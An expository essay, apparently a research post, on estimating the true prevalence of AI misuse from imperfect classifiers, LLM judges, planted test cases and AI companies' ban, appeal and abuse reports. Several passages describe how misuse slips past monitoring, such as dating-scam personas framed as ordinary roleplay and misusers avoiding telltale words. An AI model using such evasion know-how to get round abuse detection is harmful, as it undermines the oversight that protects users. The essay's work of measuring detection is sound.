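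Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, ran Cisco's scanner on skills from the Skills.sh marketplace, and it flagged 14% of them. Correcting that figure with the error rates from *The Devil Wears Markdown* gives a true rate of about −113%, and using the rates from *MaliciousSkillBench* gives more than 900%. Neither pair of error rates can be right for this marketplace, at least with the settings Holzbauer and colleagues used.

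Assuming the wrong specificity can also produce a believable answer, which is harder to recognize as an error than an impossible one. If the classifier in the earlier example has a specificity of 95.5% on real conversations, but the company assumes 99%, the corrected rate will be about 4%, forty times the true rate.

### Language models as judges

Language models can label millions of conversations, but their measured accuracy is often too low to measure rare misuse. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. Measured against human labels for 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The study therefore sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the model labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. A judge with these error rates would flag 3.2% of conversations if none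 were misuse and 3.3% if one in a thousand were.

Other judges miss most of what they should find. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They looked for defects in its service, such as ignoring a customer's confirmation, so their results don't measure how common misuse is.

A script generated test conversations, and a language model scored each one on whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. An automatic gate then passed or failed the conversation. In one batch, people reading the transcripts found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none.

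Zhang and colleagues use the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate the true rate from the rate such a gate reports. If the gate fails 10% of conversations, has a sensitivity of 18% and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 0.10 / 0.18, or 56%. If it fails the same 10% but has a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is 0.05 / 0.17, or 29%.

They acknowledge that this range of 29% to 56% is only an illustration. They assumed a value for the specificity, and if it were 90%, the corrected rate would be zero. Their sensitivity is also the share of recurring problems that the gate caught, but the formula requires the share of defective conversations that it caught.

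When the gate reports zero, the numerator becomes specificity minus one, which can't be positive. The formula therefore gives a true rate of zero or less, even for the batch in which people found 23 defects. A zero can still set an upper limit on the true rate if the sensitivity is known, but not if the judge may catch nothing. If a judge flags none of 10,000 random conversations and is known to catch 20% of misuse, the upper limit is about 0.15%, five times what it would be for a perfect judge.

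Most of the misses came from the design of the scoring system and the gate rather than from the language model. The model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, but the scoring system had no category for either, and 113 ended up under "brand voice". None of the notes affected the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The missed defects are therefore weak evidence of what the model can recognise. An abuse team could lose cases the same way if its classifier had no category for a new kind of fraud.

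Human labels have errors too. When two people independently checked 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on 8 conversations, and 7 of those had a real defect that one of them had missed.

### How much of the web is AI-written

A better approach is to estimate the error rates and the prevalence together. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend this for medical surveys, so that uncertainty about the test's error rates widens the interval around the prevalence estimate. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, use this approach to estimate how much web text is AI-written or AI-edited. Most such text isn't misuse, but a company could estimate misuse the same way.

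Visokay and colleagues drew a random sample of 5.1 million pages, covering January 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The classifier Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars, a detector that works differently, also scored the pages containing English. They set the detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts.

To measure false alarms on real pages, they used pages archived before 2022, when very little AI text was online. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged only two of the 20,100 old pages it checked, and Open Pangram had flagged neither of them, which supports treating Open Pangram's flags as mistakes.

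Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has labelled the AI-written pages on the web. Visokay and colleagues used benchmarks instead. Open Pangram caught about 73% of the fully AI-written English text in these benchmarks, but only 36% of the AI-written text in other languages. They excluded one benchmark because Open Pangram had trained on similar data. Including it would have raised the sensitivity estimate for English to 90% and lowered the prevalence estimate by roughly 20%.

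The estimated share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026 is about 24%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimate comes from a single statistical model that combines the sample, the detectors' results and the uncertainty about the detectors' errors.

Visokay and colleagues checked the model's assumption that the two detectors make mistakes independently. On old English-language pages, the detectors had 5,278 flagged pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But the detectors tended to miss the same AI-written benchmark texts, which makes the prevalence estimate too low.

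The interval is probably still too narrow. More than half of the non-English pages are in languages that none of the tests covered, and the AI texts in the non-English benchmark came from models from around 2023. If Open Pangram catches half of non-English AI text instead of 36%, the estimate for non-English pages would drop from 17% to about 12%, and the overall estimate would drop by nearly two percentage points, below the bottom of the interval. The statistical model allows for some change in sensitivity, but the data can't show how large it was, because a more sensitive detector and more AI text on the web would both produce more flags.

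Misuse would be harder to measure this way. A quarter of web pages is a large enough share to stand out from a few percent of false alarms, but a misuse rate of 0.1% would not be. A chatbot company also has no archive of conversations from before anyone could misuse its chatbot.

### Checking flagged and unflagged items separately

When misuse is rare, people can check the flags directly, as a human annotator did for Grok's images. In the example with a million conversations, the classifier raised 10,890 flags, 900 of them correct. Someone who checks 1,000 randomly chosen flags will find about 83 real cases, which gives an estimate of about 900 correct flags in total, with a margin of error of about 185. This avoids having to estimate the specificity precisely, which would take more than a million labels.

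As with the two-layer sample, the unflagged conversations are the harder part. Only 100 of the 989,110 are missed cases, so a random check of 10,000 would find about one on average.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, apply this approach to another rare event, mentions of pregnancy in five million Texas police reports on car crashes:

1. A word search flagged 6,840 reports.
2. A model read these and confirmed 5,333.
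3. People labelled a sample of the flagged reports without seeing the model's answers. Rafe and Das used these labels to correct for the model's errors among the flagged reports, where 78% were real cases and small errors in specificity mattered little.
4. The model also read 499,306 random reports that the search had not flagged, and people checked every one that it labelled positive or borderline.

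The corrected total was 5,467, with an interval of 5,306 to 5,577. Nearly all of the 134 cases added to the model's count came from the unflagged reports. The word search missed so few cases because police officers have no reason to avoid the word "pregnant". A company would have to check many more unflagged conversations, because people who misuse AI have reason to avoid words that would give them away.

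Human labels can also correct for a judge's errors without separate estimates of its sensitivity and specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method that takes the rate people found in a labelled subsample and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's flag rates in the full sample and the subsample. If misuse is very rare, though, the subsample may contain no real cases.

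Companies also need separate error rates for each language and type of misuse. Among pages from before 2022, Open Pangram flagged bilingual ones six times as often as English-only ones, although almost none of either contained AI text. A chatbot company that used one error rate for all its users could conclude that people who write in two languages misuse its product more, when its classifier just makes more mistakes on their writing. Pinterest faces the same issue, and Dobi and colleagues analyse how labelling errors affect its estimates.

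### When reviewers disagree about intent

All these corrections assume that each item has a correct label. But a security researcher and a criminal can ask a chatbot for the same demonstration of a software flaw, and the conversation may not show which of them is asking.

Experts disagree even about how dangerous such a request is. In *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), three security experts rated 430 requests for code demonstrating a known flaw, using a four-point scale for how close a correct answer would bring someone to a working attack. Despite detailed guidelines, pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. They would probably have found it harder to judge what the person asking intended.

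Reviewers would agree more often on ordinary conversations, since most are clearly harmless. But when misuse is rare, a small share of borderline conversations can greatly change the estimated rate. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 obvious cases of misuse and 10,000 security questions that either an attacker or a defender might ask. A reviewer who treats 5% of those questions as attacks will report a rate of 0.15%, and one who treats 15% as attacks will report 0.25%. A larger sample would make each reviewer's estimate more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement between them.

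Scanners for malicious skills have the same difficulty. *SkillsMetric* scored 138,133 skills, and manual review found that the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools, such as programs for testing a company's defences. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33.

More context can resolve some of these cases. Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model compare flagged skills with the software projects they belonged to, and only 15 of 2,887 still looked suspicious. Some of the other 2,872 may still be malicious, because an attacker can write convincing documentation and the analysis cleared projects it classed as security tools. Two researchers examined 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged them all harmless, but that sample is too small to rule out a malicious share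 of up to about 15%.

A chatbot company could look at the rest of an account's history in the same way, for instance to see whether the user went on to attack a real website. If it still can't tell whether a conversation was misuse, it could publish two rates, one counting only conversations that all its reviewers call misuse and one counting those that at least one reviewer does. In the example with 10,000 ambiguous security questions, the two rates could be as far apart as 0.1% and 1.1%.

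## Can the chance of being caught be measured?

A company that knew its detection probability could estimate total misuse without labelling a random sample of everything. It would only have to divide:

total cases = correctly caught cases / detection probability

The caught cases alone aren't enough to estimate the chance of being caught, but there are two other ways to measure it. A company can plant known cases and count how many its detectors find. Or researchers can wait for an event that puts one group under unusually close scrutiny, then compare how much misuse is discovered in that group with how much is discovered elsewhere.

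### Planting known cases

Suppose a chatbot company's staff open 50 accounts that behave like fraudsters' accounts, without telling the abuse team. The team catches 20 of them, so its detection probability is 40%. If it catches 600 real fraudsters over the same period, there were probably about 1,500 in total (600 / 0.4), of whom it missed about 900.

With only 50 planted accounts, the share caught depends a good deal on luck, so the true detection probability could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. That puts the number of fraudsters between about 1,100 and 2,200. Planting 500 accounts and catching 200 would narrow the range to 1,350 to 1,680. The range is much wider when detection is poor. If the team had caught 2 of the 50 planted accounts and 60 real fraudsters, the estimate would still be 1,500, but the range would be about 450 to 5,400.

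Plant-capture estimates the chance of being caught by planting known cases and counting how many are detected. It is a form of capture-recapture in which the planted cases replace one of the lists, so it doesn't require two detectors that miss cases independently. Instead, it assumes that real cases are as likely to be caught as planted ones.

The US Census Bureau tried the method on homeless people in five cities on one night in March 1990. It sent out people trained to dress and act as if they were homeless, and after the count they filled in questionnaires about whether the census workers had noticed them. Wang, Lysy and Béliveau (2024), in *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures*, reanalyse the results. The workers often counted people from a distance and couldn't tell which of them were plants, so the formula has to subtract the plants at the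 end:

homeless people = total count / detection probability − number of plants

In New York the workers counted 1,240 people and caught about 70% of the 94 plants. That gives 1,240 / 0.70 − 94, or about 1,680 homeless people in the areas searched. The full model gives 1,709, with a 95% interval from 1,494 to 2,056.

Thirteen of the New York plants didn't know whether anyone had counted them. Treating all 13 as counted lowers the estimate to about 1,530, and treating them all as missed raises it to about 1,880. Wang and colleagues instead assume that the unsure plants were counted as often as the other plants whom nobody interviewed, and they admit that this can't be tested. Chicago had only 13 plants. Two were interviewed, 6 were sure that the workers had missed them, and 5 were unsure. The interval there runs from 11 to 156 homeless people.

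### Whom the plants resemble

The census plants had instructions to stay where the workers could see them. Many homeless people sleep out of sight, so 70% was probably too high for them and the estimate of about 1,700 too low.

The main objection to planted cases of AI misuse is that staff can plant only the kinds of misuse they have thought of, and the detectors were probably built with the same kinds in mind. Suppose only half of the real fraudsters behave like the planted accounts, and the company catches just 10% of the other half. Its overall detection probability is then 25% instead of 40%, and its 600 catches imply 2,400 fraudsters instead of 1,500.

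Planting several kinds of case helps if the mix is right. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, census workers find 90% of the people at easy sites and 40% at hard ones. With 900 people at easy sites and 600 at hard ones, the workers would count 1,050. Someone who had planted people only at the easy sites would estimate the total at about 1,170 instead of 1,500.

Planted accounts can also make detection look worse than it is if many real fraudsters are caught through complaints. Nobody loses money to a planted scam, so no victim complains and no bank blocks the account. An estimate of undetected misuse based on planted accounts can therefore be too high, although it is likely to be too low for careful or unusual offenders.

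### AI-written answers in real exams

Universities have run the best-known tests of this kind involving AI. In summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues used fake student accounts to submit 63 answers written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading without telling the markers (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The markers had guidance on spotting misconduct, but the marking system had no AI-detection software.

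They flagged 4 of the 63 submissions (6%) for any reason, and mentioned AI in only 2 of those. All four were among the 46 sets of short answers; they flagged none of the 17 essays. Because the numbers are small, the true detection probability could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, so each correctly flagged paper might represent between 7 and 40 AI-written ones. Even that range may be too narrow, because the 63 submissions came from one model and two standard prompts.

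Scarfe and colleagues say they had no way to estimate how many real students used AI. To do so, they would have needed to know how many real students the markers had correctly flagged. If the markers had correctly flagged 10 (an invented figure), a 6% chance of detection would imply that about 160 of the 1,134 papers students submitted were AI-written. The researchers also think 6% is probably too high for real cheating, because they submitted the model's text almost unchanged and a student would probably take more care.

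*Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, suggests the figure may also be low because markers notice something odd but don't report it, since they can't easily prove that AI was involved. That would matter a lot in a study of whether people can recognise AI writing. It matters less for estimating total misuse from recorded cases, because a university's misconduct records also leave out unreported suspicions.

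Later blind tests had similar results. For *Generative artificial intelligence vs law students*, five tutors at an Australian law school marked 10 AI-generated papers mixed with student papers from a 2023 criminal law exam. None of the tutors suspected the AI papers, according to the news site UOWTV. With only 10 papers, even a 26% chance of detecting each one would produce no catches one time in twenty. For *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) slipped lightly edited solutions by two OpenAI models into two take-home algorithms exams at ETH Zurich. Only one of the eight exercises had a grader who reported being suspicious while marking.

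All these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Today's models write better, but markers are also more alert to AI, so the 6% figure is not a reliable estimate for a current exam.

Results from markers who know that AI is present shouldn't be mixed with results from blind markers. In *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025) told four pairs of markers that AI had written or altered some of the 21 pieces of work they were given. The pairs classified between 7 and 18 pieces correctly. AI had a part in 12 of the 21, so a pair that labelled every piece as AI would have got 12 right.

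*Assessment of Large Language Model Performance on Medical School Essay-Style Concept Appraisal* shows why a detection test needs innocent cases as well as planted ones. Assessors who had to name the source of each answer recognised 9 of 20 AI-written answers, or 45%. That figure can't be used alone as a detection probability, because they also got 21 of the 48 student answers wrong. If they took those 21 for AI, they suspected 44% of student answers, almost the same rate as for AI-written ones. Dividing the number of suspected answers by 0.45 would then give a high estimate of AI use even in a class where nobody had used AI.

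### When one group comes under sudden scrutiny

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate the chance that fraud is caught, because researchers can't plant fake frauds in large companies' accounts to test their auditors. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies until the scandal at one of its clients, Enron, destroyed it. Its other clients had not caused the collapse, but they all had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to examine the old accounts closely, and journalists and investors were looking too.

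The final version of the study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could expose these frauds but could not have deterred anyone from starting them. For each group, the share of companies caught is the share committing fraud multiplied by the detection probability:

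share caught elsewhere / share caught at Andersen's clients = (fraud rate × ordinary detection) / (fraud rate × detection under scrutiny)

If Andersen's clients and other companies commit fraud at the same rate, the fraud rates cancel when the share of other companies caught is divided by the share of Andersen's clients caught. If scrutiny also exposes every fraud among Andersen's clients, this ratio equals the ordinary probability of detection. For example, if 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's clients were caught, the ordinary probability of detection would be one third.

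The study applies this to four overlapping measures of misconduct:

| Measure | Cases | Estimated ordinary detection |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the stock market regulator | 59 | 52% |

Its preferred estimate is that 33% of frauds are detected, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives about 10% of large companies committing fraud, whether detected or not. The 2014 draft estimated that one quarter of frauds were detected and that one company in seven was committing fraud.

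### What scrutiny gets wrong

The 33% estimate for ordinary detection assumes that fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as at other companies, and the evidence supports this. On eight measures of misconduct from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies, and in 2004 to 2006, once the scrutiny had faded, the two groups were caught about equally often. If fraud had been 50% more common among Andersen's clients, the estimate would be about 50%.

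Some frauds also escape close scrutiny. If the new auditors and everyone else exposed only 70% of the frauds at Andersen's clients, the ordinary detection rate was 0.33 × 0.7, or about 23%. Enron's collapse probably also led people to look harder at all companies, which would raise the number of frauds caught at companies Andersen didn't audit and make the ordinary detection rate look higher than it was. The economists therefore treat 33% as an upper limit on detection, and so 10% as a lower limit on fraud.

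That holds only if the additional catches were real. A new auditor who fears being blamed for a predecessor's work may insist on correcting entries that another auditor would reasonably have left alone. Companies can correct their accounts without anyone having intended to deceive, and the lawsuits ended in settlements, so the study measures alleged fraud. If scrutiny produced more false alarms as well as true catches, the 33% estimate could be too low.

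The result also depends on the choice of 33% as the detection rate. That figure pools the two measures that auditors are most likely to affect, which are also the two with the lowest detection. The study applies it to securities fraud lawsuits, although its own estimate for those was 47%. Dividing 3.4% by 0.47 gives 7% of companies instead of 10%. The economists argue that 47% is too high for lawsuits because the new auditors could not have exposed offences such as price-fixing. That is plausible, but different kinds of offences may have different chances of discovery, as robbery and rape do in police records.

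### A proctored exam at Brown

An economics class at Brown University faced something like sudden scrutiny in spring 2026. After the students averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm, the professor announced that the final would be supervised. Of the 86 students, 27 dropped the course or skipped the final, including about 22 with perfect midterm scores. The 59 who took the final averaged 48.8, down from 95.7 on the midterm. The professor concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

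Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, found that students' midterm scores barely predicted their final exam scores. The correlation was 0.06, when it should have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7 if scores had fallen only because of things like nerves or a harder exam. AI-written midterms would explain the low correlation, but so would a final that tested largely different skills, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Topaz and Bahl therefore decline to estimate how many students cheated.

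In the Andersen case, new auditors re-examined old accounts. The supervised final was a new exam, so it didn't recheck the midterm papers. There was also no second class, taught and tested in the same way but without the AI, to show how far scores fall when nobody has cheated. The drop in scores is good reason to suspect cheating, but it isn't a count of caught cases and can't be converted into a detection probability.

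### Rates from AI companies

Anthropic's number of banned accounts and its estimate of revenue from rule-breaking customers both cover only what it caught, so neither gives the probability of being caught, which is needed to estimate the total. The most readily available detection rates are for software that recognises AI-written text, and they show that the choice of rate matters. Scarfe and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew a detector that recognised only 26% of AI-written text. Turnitin, which sells software for checking student work, first claimed a rate of 97% for its own detector, then found that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory. A thousand correct detections would imply about 1,030 AI-written documents at a rate of 97% and about 3,850 at 26%.

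To scale up a ban count, a company needs to know the chance that a misuser is banned by any route, not just its classifier's sensitivity. It could measure that chance without waiting for a scandal by choosing 100,000 accounts at random and having investigators review the past three months of each. If they found 90 misusers, 18 of whom the company had already banned, the chance would be about 20%, with a range from 13% to 29%. This would cost as much as any other random sample, but the company could keep using the 20% to scale up later ban counts until its detectors, rules or users' behaviour changed.

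The company could also test the investigators by planting fake cases among the 100,000. If they found only 80% of the fakes, that would suggest they had missed another 18 real misusers besides the 72 they newly found, and that ordinary detection catches about 17% of misusers. The test would reveal little about kinds of misuse that nobody at the company had thought to imitate.

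## What AI companies' abuse reports allow a reader to infer

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the share of misusers they catch. Both publish totals, such as the number of accounts they banned or reported, which cover every case but give no details. Both also publish case studies that describe a few disrupted networks very closely. A third source is Anthropic's detailed analysis of a selected set of banned accounts, which looks the most like research and is the easiest to misread.

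### An eightfold rise in bans

Anthropic has published ban totals for four half-years. The last two columns follow from the others:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
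| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans fell by 37% in early 2025, when AI use was growing fast, and rose nearly eightfold a year later. Misuse is unlikely to have followed the same path.

The rules behind the count may have changed too. For early 2025, Anthropic gave only one ground for a ban, a breach of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. For late 2025, it added breaches of its consumer terms, commercial terms and supported regions policy. Anthropic may have begun to count more kinds of ban, or it may only have described the same count more fully. The longer list can't explain the jump in 2026 by itself, because Anthropic gave the same grounds before and after the jump, but the company could have started to enforce some of them much more heavily.

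Anthropic's account bans grew nearly eightfold between the last two half-years, from 1.45 million to 11.4 million. Anthropic doesn't break down the total, so an outsider can't rule out that bans for harmful use stayed the same. If there were 1 million of them in each period, for example, all other bans would have risen from 450,000 to 10.4 million.

Some bans have little to do with what users asked Claude to do. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check. In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), users describe losing their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. *Claude封号简史*, a history of the bans from the Chinese business site 钛媒体, describes a user in mainland China who at first wrote only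 in English to avoid notice. He lost his account after more than a year because the system flagged him as under 18.

Kimmins (2026) reports in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that a new usage policy is aimed at people who repeatedly abuse Claude itself, so the next ban total may include a kind of ban that earlier totals did not.

A breakdown of bans by reason would help, but it could also mislead. In May 2026, Anthropic banned researchers who had used Claude to redesign toxins, some of which had possible uses as weapons, citing its policy on supported regions. A table of bans by stated reason would group them with people who had used Claude for harmless tasks from an unsupported region.

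The ban total also leaves out milder penalties. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings and limits on sharing among the company's responses to a violation. Anthropic can also warn or suspend users, so its ban total would rise if it replaced some warnings with bans.

### Why appeals can't give the rate of wrongful bans

In early 2026 people appealed about as often per ban as they had six months earlier, but their appeals succeeded three times as often. At the old success rate, about 13,000 appeals would have succeeded instead of 42,000. The figures are consistent with a larger share of Anthropic's bans being mistaken, with Anthropic reviewing appeals more generously, and with identity checks giving people a new way to show that a ban was a mistake.

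Most appeals against Anthropic's account bans fail, which could mean that nearly all the bans were correct. A Chinese technology article, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), instead treats the low success rate as evidence that Anthropic is too harsh. It assumes that most people who appealed were serious users and developers, and concludes that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand people wrongly than miss one.

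Applying the 10.6% appeal success rate to all 11.4 million bans is no better. The result, 1.2 million wrongful bans, holds only if people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned. Someone who lost a year of work has a strong reason to appeal, while a casual user may switch to another chatbot. A reseller with thousands of accounts may find it cheaper to open new ones, or may have a language model write thousands of appeals.

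Very different numbers of mistakes could lead to the same 42,000 reversals:

| Wrongful bans | Share of all bans | Share of wrongly banned people who appeal and win |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 42% |
| 2 million | 17.5% | 2.1% |

The number of mistaken bans could be lower than 42,000, since a company can reverse a correct ban, for instance to give someone a second chance. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen bans would be far more informative, because the result wouldn't depend on who had appealed. If reviewers found 50 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points.

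### Child safety reports and EU reports

Both companies also publish how many reports they send to NCMEC, the nonprofit that received Amazon's million mistaken ones. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports, and Anthropic lists 15,079. Neither company gives its number of users or uploads alongside its figure, so the counts don't show that ChatGPT users are eight times as likely to upload abuse images.

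The 126,597 reports OpenAI filed in those six months could concern a much smaller number of users. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or the same piece of content, and that its count includes supplemental reports. If each report concerns a single user, the number of reports is an upper limit on the number of users reported.

Anthropic breaks its figure down by how it found the material, which makes it more useful than the ban total:

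| How Anthropic found the case | Reports, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Match with the hash of a known abuse image | 12,614 |
| Classifier that looks for images not yet in a database | 2,018 |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 |

(These rows add up to 254 fewer than the published total.) For late 2025, Anthropic counted 5,005 pieces of content instead of reports. In early 2026, OpenAI's number of reports was almost the same as its number of pieces of content, which was 126,226. If the two counts are also close at Anthropic, its hash matches rose at least 2.5-fold in half a year, because there were at most 5,005 in late 2025. In that case, the classifier for new images can't explain most of the rise, but more users, more uploads, a larger database of hashes or a looser threshold for matches could.

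The European Union's Digital Services Act requires another set of figures. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company divides its moderation actions by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction. A reader who suspects that a new detection tool caused a rise in actions can check whether those from automated detection grew faster than the rest, which isn't possible with the worldwide ban totals.

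The EU figures are easy to misread. If OpenAI removes 1,000 shared items and closes the account behind each one, it reports 2,000 actions. It counts warnings as suspensions, so the total for suspensions includes people who never lost access. It lists user complaints under the violation the user alleged, even when its reviewers found a different one or none.

The figures also cover only part of each company's business. OpenAI's figures cover users in the EU, and the services it lists don't include its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the features of the Claude.ai website and apps that fall under the Act. Anthropic says the EU's template doesn't always suit a service like Claude. OpenAI warns that the data may not be comparable between services or periods, so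 dividing one company's EU figures by the other's would be unwise.

### Two influence operations

Case studies are much better evidence about how people misuse AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation in Latin America that the company calls "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it calls "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian group ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, under a fake director named Mia Clark. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), the operators used ChatGPT to draft reports about wages, hiring and firing, which is why OpenAI thinks they controlled the center. Its staff in Latin America apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. The group also faked a recording of an employee of Bolivia's state water company claiming the government was about to cut off water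 to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the invented journalists' names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The group's social media comments drew few likes or replies.

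Readers can accept much of this evidence without trusting the operators, who had reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked the operators' claimed results and found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. Fact-checks and official denials are also public, so outsiders can confirm that at least some of the fakes spread.

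The report therefore shows that a state-linked group can run a front organisation with help from ChatGPT and provoke a government into responding, but not how many groups do so. OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6, and most get a 1 or a 2. It gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, so these two are unusual even among the operations it catches.

Readers also can't infer from the high ratings that influence operations are becoming more effective, because the more operations OpenAI examines, the more likely it is to find a rare successful one. If 2% of operations had always deserved a 5 or a 6, there would be a 64% chance of finding at least one among the first 50.

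The Russian group that OpenAI identified mostly used ChatGPT to write up its work for superiors, so its conversations included evidence against it. OpenAI might miss a group that used ChatGPT only to translate articles, because those conversations would include very little evidence. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI put such requests in a "gray zone", because translating a text or building a website can be either innocent or part of an operation.

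Outside help also affects which cases companies find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into scammers in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Scammers who contact their victims on a service that shares no leads may be harder for OpenAI to find.

Case studies do contain one kind of number that could help with an estimate, which is how long an operation lasted. The first article that OpenAI linked to the fake Iranian journalists appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, about 15 months later. Suppose 12 such operations start every year and OpenAI eventually catches all of them, after 15 months on average. The number running at any moment is the number that start each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts:

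12 × 1.25 = 15

So 15 operations would be running unnoticed at any given time, even if OpenAI eventually caught every one. The true average duration is probably longer than the durations of caught operations suggest, because those exclude operations that nobody catches.

### How little of the total the cases explain

Anthropic describes its cases in similar detail. In one, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary roleplay and no single conversation revealed the deception, so a reviewer who read one at random would probably have judged it innocent.

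Such cases don't show what the 11.4 million bans were for. Anthropic gives account numbers mainly for distillation by rival laboratories. It attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba, a network of 5,380 to Moonshot, more than 1,500 accounts to Xiaomi and 273 to Zhipu. With the 24,000 accounts it disclosed in February 2026, the total is about 36,000, or 0.3% of the bans in the first half of the year. The share is lower if some of these accounts were banned outside those six months.

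Anthropic came closest to a survey when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible military uses. This is more informative than a handful of chosen cases because the search covered a defined period and group. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the efforts had possible military uses or how much activity it searched, so readers can't calculate a rate.

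### The 832 accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyse 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match each user's actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

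The 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic caught and had enough detail about. An attacker who spends weeks working through a break-in with Claude probably leaves more detail than someone who asks for one malicious script. Four-fifths of the 832 misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but this doesn't mean that four-fifths of all attackers do.

Guru and colleagues' most prominent finding is that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For every 100 low-risk accounts, there were about 50 riskier ones in the first period and 128 in the second. If attackers hadn't changed, Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to rise about 2.5-fold to produce this shift.

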